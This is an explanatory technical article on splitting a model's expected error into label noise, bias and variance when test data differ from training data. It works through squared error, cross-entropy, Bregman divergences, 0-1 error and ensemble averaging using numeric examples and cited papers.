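# Bias, variance and ensemble averaging when test data differ from training data

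## What are bias and variance when the test data differ from the training data?

Bias and variance are two parts of the average error of a machine-learning method. Models of the same kind, trained on different samples of data or from different random starting points, will disagree somewhat about any given input. Bias is the error of their average prediction, and variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied this split, which statisticians had long used, to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They already expected flexible methods to give essentially unpredictable results for inputs far from the training examples.

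A supervised model takes an input x, such as an image, and predicts a label y. It learns from examples from a training distribution, also called the source, and then makes predictions on examples from a test distribution. A loss function compares each prediction with the true label. Squared error, the square of the difference between the two, is the simplest to analyse. The risk is the expected loss over a distribution. When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, the risk on the test distribution is called the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk.

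The learning procedure is everything that turns a training set and a random seed into a model, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of training steps. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models into one prediction. In a deep ensemble, the models are neural networks trained on the same training set with different seeds.

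### Two kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. PACS, a standard image collection, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains classifiers on all but one of these styles and tests them on the one left out. A sketch of a horse, for example, still has the label "horse", even if the training data contained no sketches.

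Correlation shift is a change in the relation between input and label. The usual example is Colored MNIST, a toy dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which a model must tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and each digit is coloured red or green. The dataset's designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses shape alone can reach only 75% accuracy. During training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. *Fishr* (2021) reports that a green digit has the label "high" 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% of the time in the other. At test the figure is only 10%, so a model that has learned to rely on colour is wrong 90% of the time.

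Here, the right answer for the same picture differs between the training and test data. For a green 7, applying Bayes' rule to the flip rate and the colour rates gives the label "high" a probability of about 96% and 92% in the two training parts, but 25% in the test set. No amount of extra training data from the source would reveal this difference.

The names for these shifts overlap but don't match exactly. Ye and colleagues define "diversity shift" and "correlation shift" through features that do not cause the label, such as colour or drawing style. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but go with different labels. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) equates diversity shift with covariate shift, whereas *Rethinking GA2Ms*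 (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls it a generalisation of covariate shift. Treating the two as the same is enough for splitting the error.

Real datasets can mix the two kinds of shift. When Ye and colleagues estimated both, most existing benchmarks showed mainly one or the other. But ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet photo benchmark that looks almost identical to the original, showed non-trivial correlation shift.

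A misleading cue that flips at test time can also be, strictly speaking, covariate shift rather than correlation shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant of Colored MNIST without label flips, where the digit alone determines the label and a selection rule determines which combinations of colour and digit enter the data. The share of high digits that are green still drops from 90% and 80% in training to 10% at test. This is covariate shift because the relation between the whole image and its label never changes. A green 7, for example, is always labelled "high". A network that relies on colour will still fail on the test data.

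### Splitting the squared error

Geman and colleagues derive the split at any fixed input x, and the argument needs little more than school algebra. Let x be a test input from the shifted distribution and y its label. Write g for the average label at x under the test distribution; if labels are free of noise, g is just the correct answer. Write f for the prediction of one trained model. This f is random, because the training set (a sample from the source distribution) and the seed are random. Finally, write m for the average of f over all the trainings that could have happened. This is the central prediction, the point around which variance is measured. (For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a similar split holds with a different kind of average.)

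The error of one model on one label is then a sum of three gaps:

y − f = (y − g) + (g − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products, and on average every cross-product is zero. For (y − g)(g − m), the reason is that g − m is a fixed number while y − g averages to zero, g being the mean of y. The same reasoning disposes of (g − m)(m − f), since m is the mean of f. The product (y − g)(m − f) needs an assumption, namely that the noise in the test label is independent of the training run. Its average is then the product of two averages, both zero. With E standing for the average over labels and trainings, what remains is

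E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − g)²] + (g − m)² + E[(f − m)²]

The terms on the right are label noise, squared bias and variance, in that order.

No step in the derivation depends on where x came from. The training distribution influences f, and through it m. The test distribution sets g, the noise, and how often each x appears. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, state the three-term split for a given test point and average over test points only afterwards, so those points can come from any distribution. Ramé and colleagues apply the split to models trained on a source domain and tested on a different target domain, assuming no label noise. The identity therefore holds under any shift, even to inputs that the training distribution could never have produced. It can fail if a test example with a noisy label leaks into the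 training set, because the model has then partly learned that noise and the last cross-product no longer vanishes.

A shift can change the size of all three terms. Heavily blurred images may have less certain labels, which raises the noise. The models may disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which raises the variance. In Colored MNIST, the target changes. If we code "high" as 1 and "low" as 0 and pool equal amounts of the two training parts, a procedure that learned the training relation perfectly would predict about 0.94 for the green 7. At test g is 0.25, so the squared bias would be roughly 0.48, with no variance.

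Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 10, without noise, and the learning procedure can produce only four models, all equally likely.

| | Familiar input | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 9, 10, 11, 10 | 12, 16, 8, 20 |
| Mean prediction | 10 | 14 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 16 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 20 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 36 |

On the shifted input, the predictions lie 2, 2, 6 and 6 away from their mean of 14. The squares of these distances average to 20, which is the variance. The errors relative to the correct answer are 2, 6, −2 and 10, and their squares average to 36, the sum of the squared bias (16) and the variance (20). Averaging the four models would remove the variance but leave a prediction that is 4 too high. The models that predict 12 and 8 are closer to the correct answer than the average is, but nobody could identify them without knowing that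 answer.

If the label is instead 7 or 13 with equal chance, its mean is still 10, the noise term is 9, and the average squared error rises to 45. Someone who sees only the labels and measures their squared distance from the mean prediction gets 49 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is 25, which is the squared bias of 16 plus the noise of 9.

With real data, measured bias usually includes label noise, because nobody knows the true mean label at each input. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, define bias relative to the label itself, so their bias term includes the noise by definition. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, keep noise separate in their formula but use the labels to estimate bias. They note that this is standard practice and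 assumes the labels are noiseless. It is mostly harmless within one test set, but it can mislead in comparisons between a familiar test set and a shifted one. If the shifted set's labels were more ambiguous or more careless, they would show up as extra bias even if the average prediction were no worse.

### What "variance" leaves out

The central prediction is an average over training runs, so it depends on which runs the average includes. Suppose the four predictions on the shifted input came from two training sets, A and B, each used with two seeds.

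| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Training set B | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Mean | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If we redraw both the training set and the seed, the squared bias is 16 and the variance is 20, as above. In a deep ensemble, we keep the training set and redraw only the seed. The variance is then 4 for either set, and the squared bias is 0 for set A and 64 for set B, or 32 on average. The average total is still 36, because variation from whatever we hold fixed now counts as bias instead of variance. A researcher who had only set B would see models whose predictions are fairly close to each other and all far too high, and might blame the architecture for an error caused by an unlucky sample.

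Neal and colleagues separate these sources with the law of total variance. Seed variance is the variance across seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets, and is 4 in the example. Data variance is the variance across training sets after averaging over seeds, and is 16. Adlam and Pennington object that the answer depends on the order of averaging. If we average over training sets first, the seeds account for none of the variance, because both have a mean of 14, and the data account for all 20. Their own decomposition has a separate term for the interaction, so it assigns 16 to the data alone, 0 to the seed alone and 4 to the interaction. The table shows this interaction, since seed 2 lowers the prediction by 4 on set A and raises it by 4 on set B, so the direction of its effect depends on the training set.

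The choice of convention can change a theory's conclusions about bias. Adlam and Pennington study a simplified network whose hidden-layer features are random and untrained. If they leave the seed out of the variance, the bias diverges near the size at which the model can just fit its training data. If they count all the randomness as variance, the bias stays finite and falls steadily as the network gets wider.

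A narrower option is to keep the training inputs and redraw only their noisy labels. Yang and colleagues call this fixed design, and they call redrawing both inputs and labels random design. The table implies that fixed design should give a larger bias and a smaller variance for the same total. Yang and colleagues say so when they define the terms, though a later passage of their paper states the opposite. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, go further and retrain nothing. They take one finished language model, vary the examples in the prompt or the random sampling of its output, and count the differences between its answers as variance. Their figures measure how consistent a single model is and do not show how a second training run would have turned out.

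"Fixed design" also has an older and stricter meaning in statistics, in which the test inputs are the training inputs with fresh labels. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) compare this setting with prediction at new inputs from the same distribution. They prove that for ordinary least squares, moving to new inputs never lowers the bias or the variance. But in heavily regularised ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients towards zero, the variance falls. According to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026), guarantees for one setting do not generally carry over to the other. Distribution shift differs from both settings because the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

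Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that textbook intuition about bias and variance developed largely in the strict fixed setting. The best-known part of that intuition is the trade-off, in which more flexible models have lower bias and higher variance. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". This trade-off is a claim about how models behave and can fail, even though the bias-variance decomposition is an identity that always holds. Neal and colleagues, for example, found that both bias and variance fell as they widened their networks.

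Curth shows the failure in a much simpler method, k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to the input. The most flexible version, k = 1, has no bias at a training input because it returns that input's own label. At a new input, the nearest example is some distance away, and the true function may have a different value there. Averaging a few neighbours on different sides of the new input can come closer to the true value. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training examples and five input features, raising k from 1 towards 10 lowered both the bias and the variance at new inputs.

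K-nearest neighbours shows that, when the test data shift, the split between bias and variance depends heavily on what is redrawn between training sets. If the training inputs are held fixed and only the labels are redrawn, the variance is the label-noise variance divided by k, however far the test input lies from the training data. Any growth in the error under covariate shift would therefore count entirely as bias. If the training inputs are redrawn too, the neighbours change from one training set to the next, and part of the same error counts as variance.

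## How does the split work for classifiers trained with cross-entropy?

A classifier usually outputs a probability for every possible label, and the usual loss for such predictions is cross-entropy. On a single example, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

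Expected cross-entropy splits into label noise, bias and variance, as squared error does. But the central prediction is not the ordinary mean of the models' predictions, and the measure of distance between two predictions depends on their order.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let r(y) be the true probability of label y at a test input x, under the test distribution. Let p(y) be the probability that one trained model gives to that label. Averaging the loss over the labels that can occur gives the cross-entropy between r and p:

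CE(r, p) = −Σ r(y) log p(y)

This is lowest when p equals r. The loss that remains even then is the entropy of the label, H(r) = −Σ r(y) log r(y). It is zero if only one label is possible and 0.693 nats if two labels are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is whatever the model loses on top of that:

KL(r ‖ p) = CE(r, p) − H(r) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, because the first distribution supplies the weights. For example, KL((0.9, 0.1) ‖ (0.5, 0.5)) is 0.368, while KL((0.5, 0.5) ‖ (0.9, 0.1)) is 0.511. The second value is larger because the prediction assigns a probability of only 0.1 to a label that occurs half the time.

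### Deriving the split

As before, E stands for the average over trainings. For each label, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models give to it:

g(y) = exp(E[log p(y)])

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so the values g(y) sum to Z, which is at most 1. Dividing by Z gives a probability distribution, c(y) = g(y)/Z. This normalised geometric mean is the central prediction for cross-entropy.

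If the label is y, the expected loss over trainings is

E[−log p(y)] = −log g(y) = −log c(y) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every label. Averaging over the labels with the weights r(y) therefore gives

E[CE(r, p)] = CE(r, c) − log Z = H(r) + KL(r ‖ c) − log Z

It remains to find out what −log Z measures. The equation holds for any label distribution r, so we can set r equal to c. Then KL(r ‖ c) is zero, and the expected loss above the entropy, E[KL(c ‖ p)], must equal −log Z. Putting this back in gives the full split:

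E[CE(r, p)] = H(r) + KL(r ‖ c) + E[KL(c ‖ p)]

The terms on the right are, in order, label noise, bias and variance. *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators* (Heskes, 1998) derived this split for any loss that comes from a KL divergence or a log-likelihood. As with squared error, the split holds under any shift, as long as the label noise is independent of the training run.

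The derivation also shows why c is the right centre. If we put an arbitrary distribution z in place of r and subtract its entropy, we get

E[KL(z ‖ p)] = KL(z ‖ c) + E[KL(c ‖ p)]

The left side is smallest when z equals c, so the central prediction is the distribution with the smallest average divergence to the trained models, just as the ordinary mean minimizes the average squared distance to them. Heskes started from this property and defined the variance as the smallest average divergence.

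One weakness of the geometric mean is that if one model gives a label a probability of exactly zero, the central prediction does too, whatever probabilities the other models give it. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, but a very small probability from one model also greatly lowers the label's probability in the central prediction.

Neural networks usually compute a score for each label, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Averaging the logits of several networks and then applying softmax gives the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, so averaging logits and averaging log-probabilities are the same method.

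### An example with two models

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the learning procedure produces one of two models with equal probability. At some test input, one model predicts (0.9, 0.1), meaning 90% for A and 10% for B. The other predicts (0.5, 0.5).

The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for A and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for B. Their sum is Z = 0.894, and dividing by Z gives the central prediction (0.75, 0.25). Averaging the two models' log-odds of A, 2.197 and 0, gives 1.099, which also corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The variance is −log Z, or 0.112 nats.

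| Loss in nats | Label is A | Label is B |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicting (0.9, 0.1) | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Model predicting (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean of the two losses | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Central prediction (0.75, 0.25) | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Arithmetic mean (0.7, 0.3) | 0.357 | 1.204 |

The central prediction's loss is 0.112 nats below the mean loss whichever label is correct. The unnormalised geometric means, 0.671 and 0.224, would give the mean losses in the table. Dividing them by 0.894 multiplies both probabilities by 1.118, which lowers the loss by log 1.118, or 0.112 nats.

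The arithmetic mean of the probabilities also has a lower loss than the mean loss, by 0.043 nats if the label is A and 0.294 if it is B. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this advantage is never negative and that it depends on the label. In the example, the central prediction has a lower loss than the arithmetic mean if the label is A, and a higher loss if it is B. Over many such inputs, their average losses would be equal if A were correct about 73% of the time.

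Some earlier splits of cross-entropy used the arithmetic mean as the centre. In this example, their variance term would be 0.043 or 0.294, depending on which label is correct. Heskes objected that a variance should measure how much the models' predictions scatter, which does not depend on the label.

So far the label has been certain. The next table keeps the same two models but makes the label random. A is correct 80% of the time in one column and 20% in the other, as could happen under correlation shift.

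| Nats | A correct 80% of the time | A correct 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bias | 0.007 | 0.666 |
| Variance | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.619 | 1.278 |

The models and their disagreement are the same in both columns, so the whole increase in loss is bias. As with squared error, only the sum of noise and bias can be measured from the observed labels alone. That sum is 0.507 and 1.167 in the two columns.

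The order of the two distributions in each KL term also matters. Cross-entropy puts the true distribution first and the model second, and the bias and variance must follow the same pattern. If only one model is possible, it is its own central prediction, so the variance is zero and the bias must equal KL(r ‖ p). If r equals c, the bias is zero and the variance must account for all of E[KL(c ‖ p)]. Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that no other order works for any asymmetric loss.

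In the example, reversing the variance to KL(p ‖ c) would give 0.108 instead of 0.112, so the parts would no longer add up to the total. Reversing the bias to KL(c ‖ r) would make it infinite if A is certainly correct, because c gives a probability of 0.25 to a label that never occurs.

If we score models by the reversed loss, KL(p ‖ r), the split works with the arithmetic mean as the central prediction. But this loss is rarely useful, because calculating it requires the true probabilities r, while cross-entropy needs only observed labels.

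### Three measures of disagreement

Uncertainty researchers also use KL divergences to measure how much ensemble members disagree. Their measures differ in the kind of mean they use and in the order of the divergence's arguments. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several, including the variance defined above, under the name "reverse modified Bregman information". Three of these measures give similar values for the two models but mean different things for the loss.

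| Measure | Value in nats | Meaning for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL(geometric mean ‖ member) | 0.112 | How much log-probability averaging lowers the loss, whatever the label |
| Mean KL(arithmetic mean ‖ member) | 0.118 | How much probability averaging lowers the expected loss if the labels follow the arithmetic mean |
| Mean KL(member ‖ arithmetic mean) | 0.102 | How much more the arithmetic mean loses than the correct member, if one member chosen at random is exactly right |

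The value of 0.118 is a weighted average of the two advantages of probability averaging. If A were correct 70% of the time, as the arithmetic mean predicts, the expected advantage would be 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.294 = 0.118. The actual advantage would differ with any other label frequencies. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) introduced this measure under the name "reverse mutual information".

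Mean KL(member ‖ arithmetic mean) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It equals the entropy of the arithmetic mean minus the average entropy of the members, which here is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that the same kind of difference arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true distribution.

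The Jensen–Shannon divergence is popular because it splits the total uncertainty of an averaged prediction into disagreement between members and each member's own uncertainty. The reverse mutual information does not allow such a split. But splitting a prediction's loss is a different task, and for cross-entropy loss only the variance around the geometric mean gives a split that holds for every label.

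Another option is to average the KL divergence over all pairs of members. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes this average as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information. For the two models, this is 0.102 + 0.118 = 0.220, if the average includes each model paired with itself, where the divergence is zero.

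The variance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can differ much more when models make confident but opposite predictions. If one model predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), both means are (0.5, 0.5), the variance is 1.61 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.64. If the probabilities are instead 0.999 and 0.001, the variance rises to 2.76, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.69, because for two models it cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.693). A study that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence in place of the variance could therefore greatly understate how much a shift has increased the variance part of the loss.

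None of these measures uses the true label, so a low value does not imply a low bias. If both models predict (0.9, 0.1), all of the measures are zero, even if the true label is B. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a related criticism, arguing that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

### Bregman divergences

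Squared error and KL divergence both belong to a family of losses called Bregman divergences, and the split works for the whole family. A Bregman divergence is built from a strictly convex function F, whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The loss for a target t and a prediction q is the height of the curve at t above the tangent line that touches it at q:

D(t, q) = F(t) − F(q) − F′(q)(t − q)

If F(q) is q², this works out to (t − q)², the squared error. With two labels, let q be the probability of label A. The negative entropy, F(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), then gives the KL divergence.

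The central prediction m for a Bregman divergence is the point where the slope F′(m) equals the average slope E[F′(q)]. A few lines of algebra give

D(t, q) = D(t, m) + D(m, q) + (F′(m) − F′(q))(t − m)

The last product averages to zero over trainings because F′(m) is the mean of F′(q). The same step removed the cross-product between bias and variance for squared error. The remaining terms are the bias, D(t, m), and the variance, which is the average of D(m, q). If the target is noisy, a similar step separates the noise, and the centre of the labels is always their ordinary mean.

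We find the central prediction by transforming each prediction with F′, taking the ordinary mean and transforming the result back. For squared error, F′(q) is 2q, so the central prediction is just the ordinary mean. For the KL divergence with two labels, F′(q) is the log-odds, which is why we averaged the log-odds to get 0.75 above. Wood and colleagues list other members of the family, such as the Itakura–Saito loss for positive numbers, whose central prediction is the harmonic mean.

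The central prediction therefore depends on the loss as well as the models. The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label, coded as (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Under this loss, the same two models have the arithmetic mean (0.7, 0.3) as their central prediction and a variance of 0.08. Their mean score is 0.26 if the label is A and 1.06 if it is B, while the arithmetic mean scores 0.18 and 0.98. Averaging the probabilities thus lowers the score by 0.08, the variance, for either label, whereas under cross-entropy the gain depended on the label.

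*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof of the general split. Researchers had long cited an earlier version, which was on Pfau's website from 2013. Pfau credits earlier work with essentially the same result, including a 2005 paper on scoring rules. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends the split to strictly proper scoring rules in general, which makes it usable for models that generate images, audio or text.

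*Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proves that the law of total variance also holds for every Bregman divergence. Researchers can therefore separate seed variance from data variance under cross-entropy, as long as they replace the ordinary mean with the central prediction at each step. The paper also shows that averaging log-probabilities leaves the bias unchanged, while averaging probabilities can raise or lower it.

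Until recently it was unclear whether any losses outside this family have such a split. Heskes's 2025 paper settles this for continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when prediction and target are equal. It calls a split clean if the noise does not depend on the predictions, the variance does not depend on the labels, the bias depends only on the two centres, and the three parts add up to the expected loss. Among these losses, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables have a clean split. The centres are also unique, so choosing a different average cannot give any other loss a clean split.

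Squared distance is therefore the only symmetric loss with a clean split, again up to a change of variables. Absolute error, which statisticians often prefer when a few extreme labels would dominate the squared error, does not have one. Heskes points out that Bregman divergences are sensitive to such outliers.

Another limitation is that the central prediction may not correspond to any model that the learning procedure could produce. Heskes repeats Brown and Ali's example of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The average of several stumps usually has several steps, so it is not a stump. Similarly, the bias of a neural network procedure is the loss of a combined prediction that perhaps no single network of the size being trained could make.

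### Why 0-1 error has no such split

Most tests of image classifiers report accuracy, the share of examples for which the model's most probable label is correct. The matching loss is 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The central prediction for this loss is the label that most trained models choose, and the natural measure of variance is the share of models that choose a different one.

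Suppose 60% of training runs produce a model that predicts A for some input, and the other 40% produce one that predicts B. The majority label is A.

| | Correct label is A | Correct label is B |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the majority label | 0 | 1 |
| Share of models that disagree with the majority | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Actual expected error | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose 60% of the models predict A and 40% predict B. If A is correct, the majority prediction's error (0) and the rate of disagreement with it (0.4) add up to the expected error. If B is correct, they add up to 1.4, which is impossible for an error rate. In that case the models that disagree with the majority are right, so their disagreement lowers the expected error from 1 to 0.6. On inputs where most models have learned a misleading cue, less consistent training would therefore give a higher average accuracy.

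Researchers have proposed many ways around this problem, but each gives up something. Heskes's 1998 note treats 0-1 error as a limiting case of cross-entropy, in which each model puts nearly all its probability on one label. If B is correct, this splits the expected error of 0.6 into a variance of 0.4 and a remainder of 0.2, the gap between the 60% and 40% shares. The variance no longer depends on the correct label, but the remainder is not the error of the majority label, so it is not a bias in the usual sense. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos criticises earlier proposals as only loosely connected to the split for squared error, and instead defines bias and variance for any loss function.

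Wood and colleagues build on an approach by James and Hastie (1997), which distinguishes the amount of variance from its effect on the error. The bias-effect is the error of the central prediction minus the error of the best possible predictor. The variance-effect is the average error of the trained models minus the error of the central prediction. In the example, the variance is 0.4 in both cases. If A is correct, the bias-effect is 0 and the variance-effect is +0.4. If B is correct, the bias-effect is 1 and the variance-effect is −0.4.

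These effects always add up to the expected error because they are differences between successive error rates. For squared error and cross-entropy, they equal the ordinary bias and variance. For 0-1 error, they depend on the correct labels, so they can't be calculated from predictions alone. With more than two possible labels, the variance-effect can differ in size from the variance. If 50% of models choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, the variance is 0.5, but the variance-effect is −0.3 if B is correct and −0.2 if C is correct.

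Wood and colleagues prove that for 0-1 error, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error also depends on the correct label, whatever the combining rule. If one of two members chooses A and the other chooses B, their average error is 0.5 whether A or B is correct. An ensemble that chooses A improves on this by 0.5 if A is correct and does worse by 0.5 if B is correct. A rule that chose B instead would only swap the two cases.

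Wood and colleagues call this difference the diversity-effect and measured it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared bagging, which trains decision trees on resampled data, with random forests, which also restrict each split to a random selection of features. The random forest was worse with few trees but overtook bagging as they added more. Its individual trees had a much higher variance-effect, but in larger ensembles a higher diversity-effect made up for it.

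*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) replaces the exact split with proven upper and lower bounds on the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible classifier. The bounds depend on two quantities. The first measures variance and is the entropy of the chosen label across training runs, which is zero if every run chooses the same label. The second is a "modal bias" that arises when the label chosen most often is not the best one.

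In a simulated task with noisy labels, Nikolaou compared five methods that all fit their training data almost perfectly. The entropy ranged from 0.007 bits for a method Nikolaou constructed for the purpose to 0.660 bits for a full-depth decision tree, and the excess error rose in the same order, from 0.001 to 0.131. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and the ranking relies on modal bias being small. Under a correlation shift, every run might choose the same wrong label, which would give zero entropy and maximum error.

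## How much variance does averaging remove?

Averaging the predictions of several models from the same learning procedure leaves the squared bias unchanged and usually reduces the variance. The reduction depends on the number of models and how strongly their predictions are correlated. For example, averaging ten models that all err in the same direction on the same inputs is hardly better than using one.

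### The variance-covariance formula

An ensemble averages the predictions of M models from one learning procedure at a test input x. As before, y is the label, g is its mean under the test distribution, and m is the central prediction. Each member's prediction fᵢ has mean m and variance V. The covariance C is the average of (fᵢ − m)(fⱼ − m) for two different members. It is positive if two members tend to lie on the same side of m, and zero if their deviations from m are unrelated.

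The ensemble's prediction f̄ also has mean m, so its squared bias is still (g − m)². Its variance is

E[(f̄ − m)²] = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(fᵢ − m)(fⱼ − m)]

In this double sum, M terms pair a member with itself and equal V. The other M(M − 1) terms pair two different members and equal C. The expected squared error of the ensemble is therefore

E[(y − f̄)²] = E[(y − g)²] + (g − m)² + V/M + C(M − 1)/M

Ueda and Nakano (1996) derived this split into noise, bias, variance and covariance in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*. If the members come from different procedures, V becomes an average over members and C an average over pairs of members.

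The shifted input in the earlier example had a squared bias of 16, a variance of 20 and no label noise. The next table gives an ensemble's expected error at that input for three values of the correlation, C/V.

| Number of members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 26 | 31 | 36 |
| 4 | 21 | 28.5 | 36 |
| 10 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| No limit | 16 | 26 | 36 |

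With four uncorrelated members, the variance falls from 20 to 5. With a correlation of 0.5, C is 10, and the error is 16 + 5 + 7.5 = 28.5. Averaging can remove at most V − C, and each added member removes less than the one before. The second removes half of V − C, the third a sixth and the fourth a twelfth.

Like the original split, the formula holds under any shift. Ramé and colleagues state it for test points from a shifted domain in their analysis of averaging network weights, for which it holds only approximately. V, C and the bias are all evaluated at the shifted inputs, and adding members does not reduce the bias. For the green 7 in Colored MNIST, an ensemble of any size would still have a squared bias of about 0.48.

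### Disagreement within one ensemble

The formula describes an average over all the ensembles that training could have produced. A related identity applies to a single ensemble and a single label. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call the spread of the members around their own average the ambiguity, and show that

(y − f̄)² = (1/M) Σ (y − fᵢ)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

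The ensemble's error is the average error of its members minus the ambiguity. This follows from writing y − fᵢ as (y − f̄) + (f̄ − fᵢ), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the differences f̄ − fᵢ sum to zero. The result holds for any set of members because the argument involves no randomness.

Suppose an ensemble contains each of the four models from the earlier example (12, 16, 8 and 20) exactly once. Their average error is 36 and their ambiguity is 20, so the ensemble's error is 36 − 20 = 16. The table's figure of 21 is higher because it is for four independent draws, which often include the same model more than once.

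Averaging the identity over all possible ensembles connects it to the variance-covariance formula. The expected ambiguity is (V − C)(M − 1)/M. For four members, this is 15 with no correlation and 7.5 with a correlation of 0.5, which are the drops from 36 to 21 and from 36 to 28.5. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) also expresses the diversity of a regression ensemble through the covariance between members.

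Ambiguity can be computed without labels, but it contains no information about the bias or the variance that the members share. If all four members predicted 14, the ambiguity would be zero but the error would still be 16. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the members' average error must be large when the ambiguity is large, but the error can also be large when the ambiguity is small.

More ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error only if the members do not get worse. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase ambiguity by withholding different training examples from each of five small networks. With 40 of the 200 examples withheld from each network, the ensemble did no better or worse than with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

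### Seed variance and data variance

The members of a deep ensemble share a training set, so their predictions are correlated. Once we fix the training set, the members are independent, because their seeds are. The covariance between them is then the variance of the mean prediction across training sets, which is the data variance. Since the total variance is the sum of seed variance and data variance, the formula becomes

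expected error = noise + squared bias + data variance + seed variance/M

In the earlier example with training sets A and B, the data variance was 16 and the seed variance was 4, so the correlation between members is 0.8. A deep ensemble of four has an expected error of 16 + 16 + 1 = 33, and a very large one has an expected error of 32. If each member also had its own new training set, the expected error with four members would be 21.

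*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the mean over all initialisations the "infinitely ensembled" predictor and the mean over all datasets the "infinitely bagged" one.

How much a deep ensemble helps therefore depends on the share of the variance that comes from seeds. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) estimates this share in a simulation based on a dataset of protein structures. One set of 50 networks trained on the same simulated labels, and another 50 trained on labels with fresh noise for each network. On 5,000 test points, label noise accounted for most of the variance when the training set had fewer than 5,000 examples, and its contribution remained significant with much more data. The simulation redrew only the labels, so new training inputs could have added more data variance.

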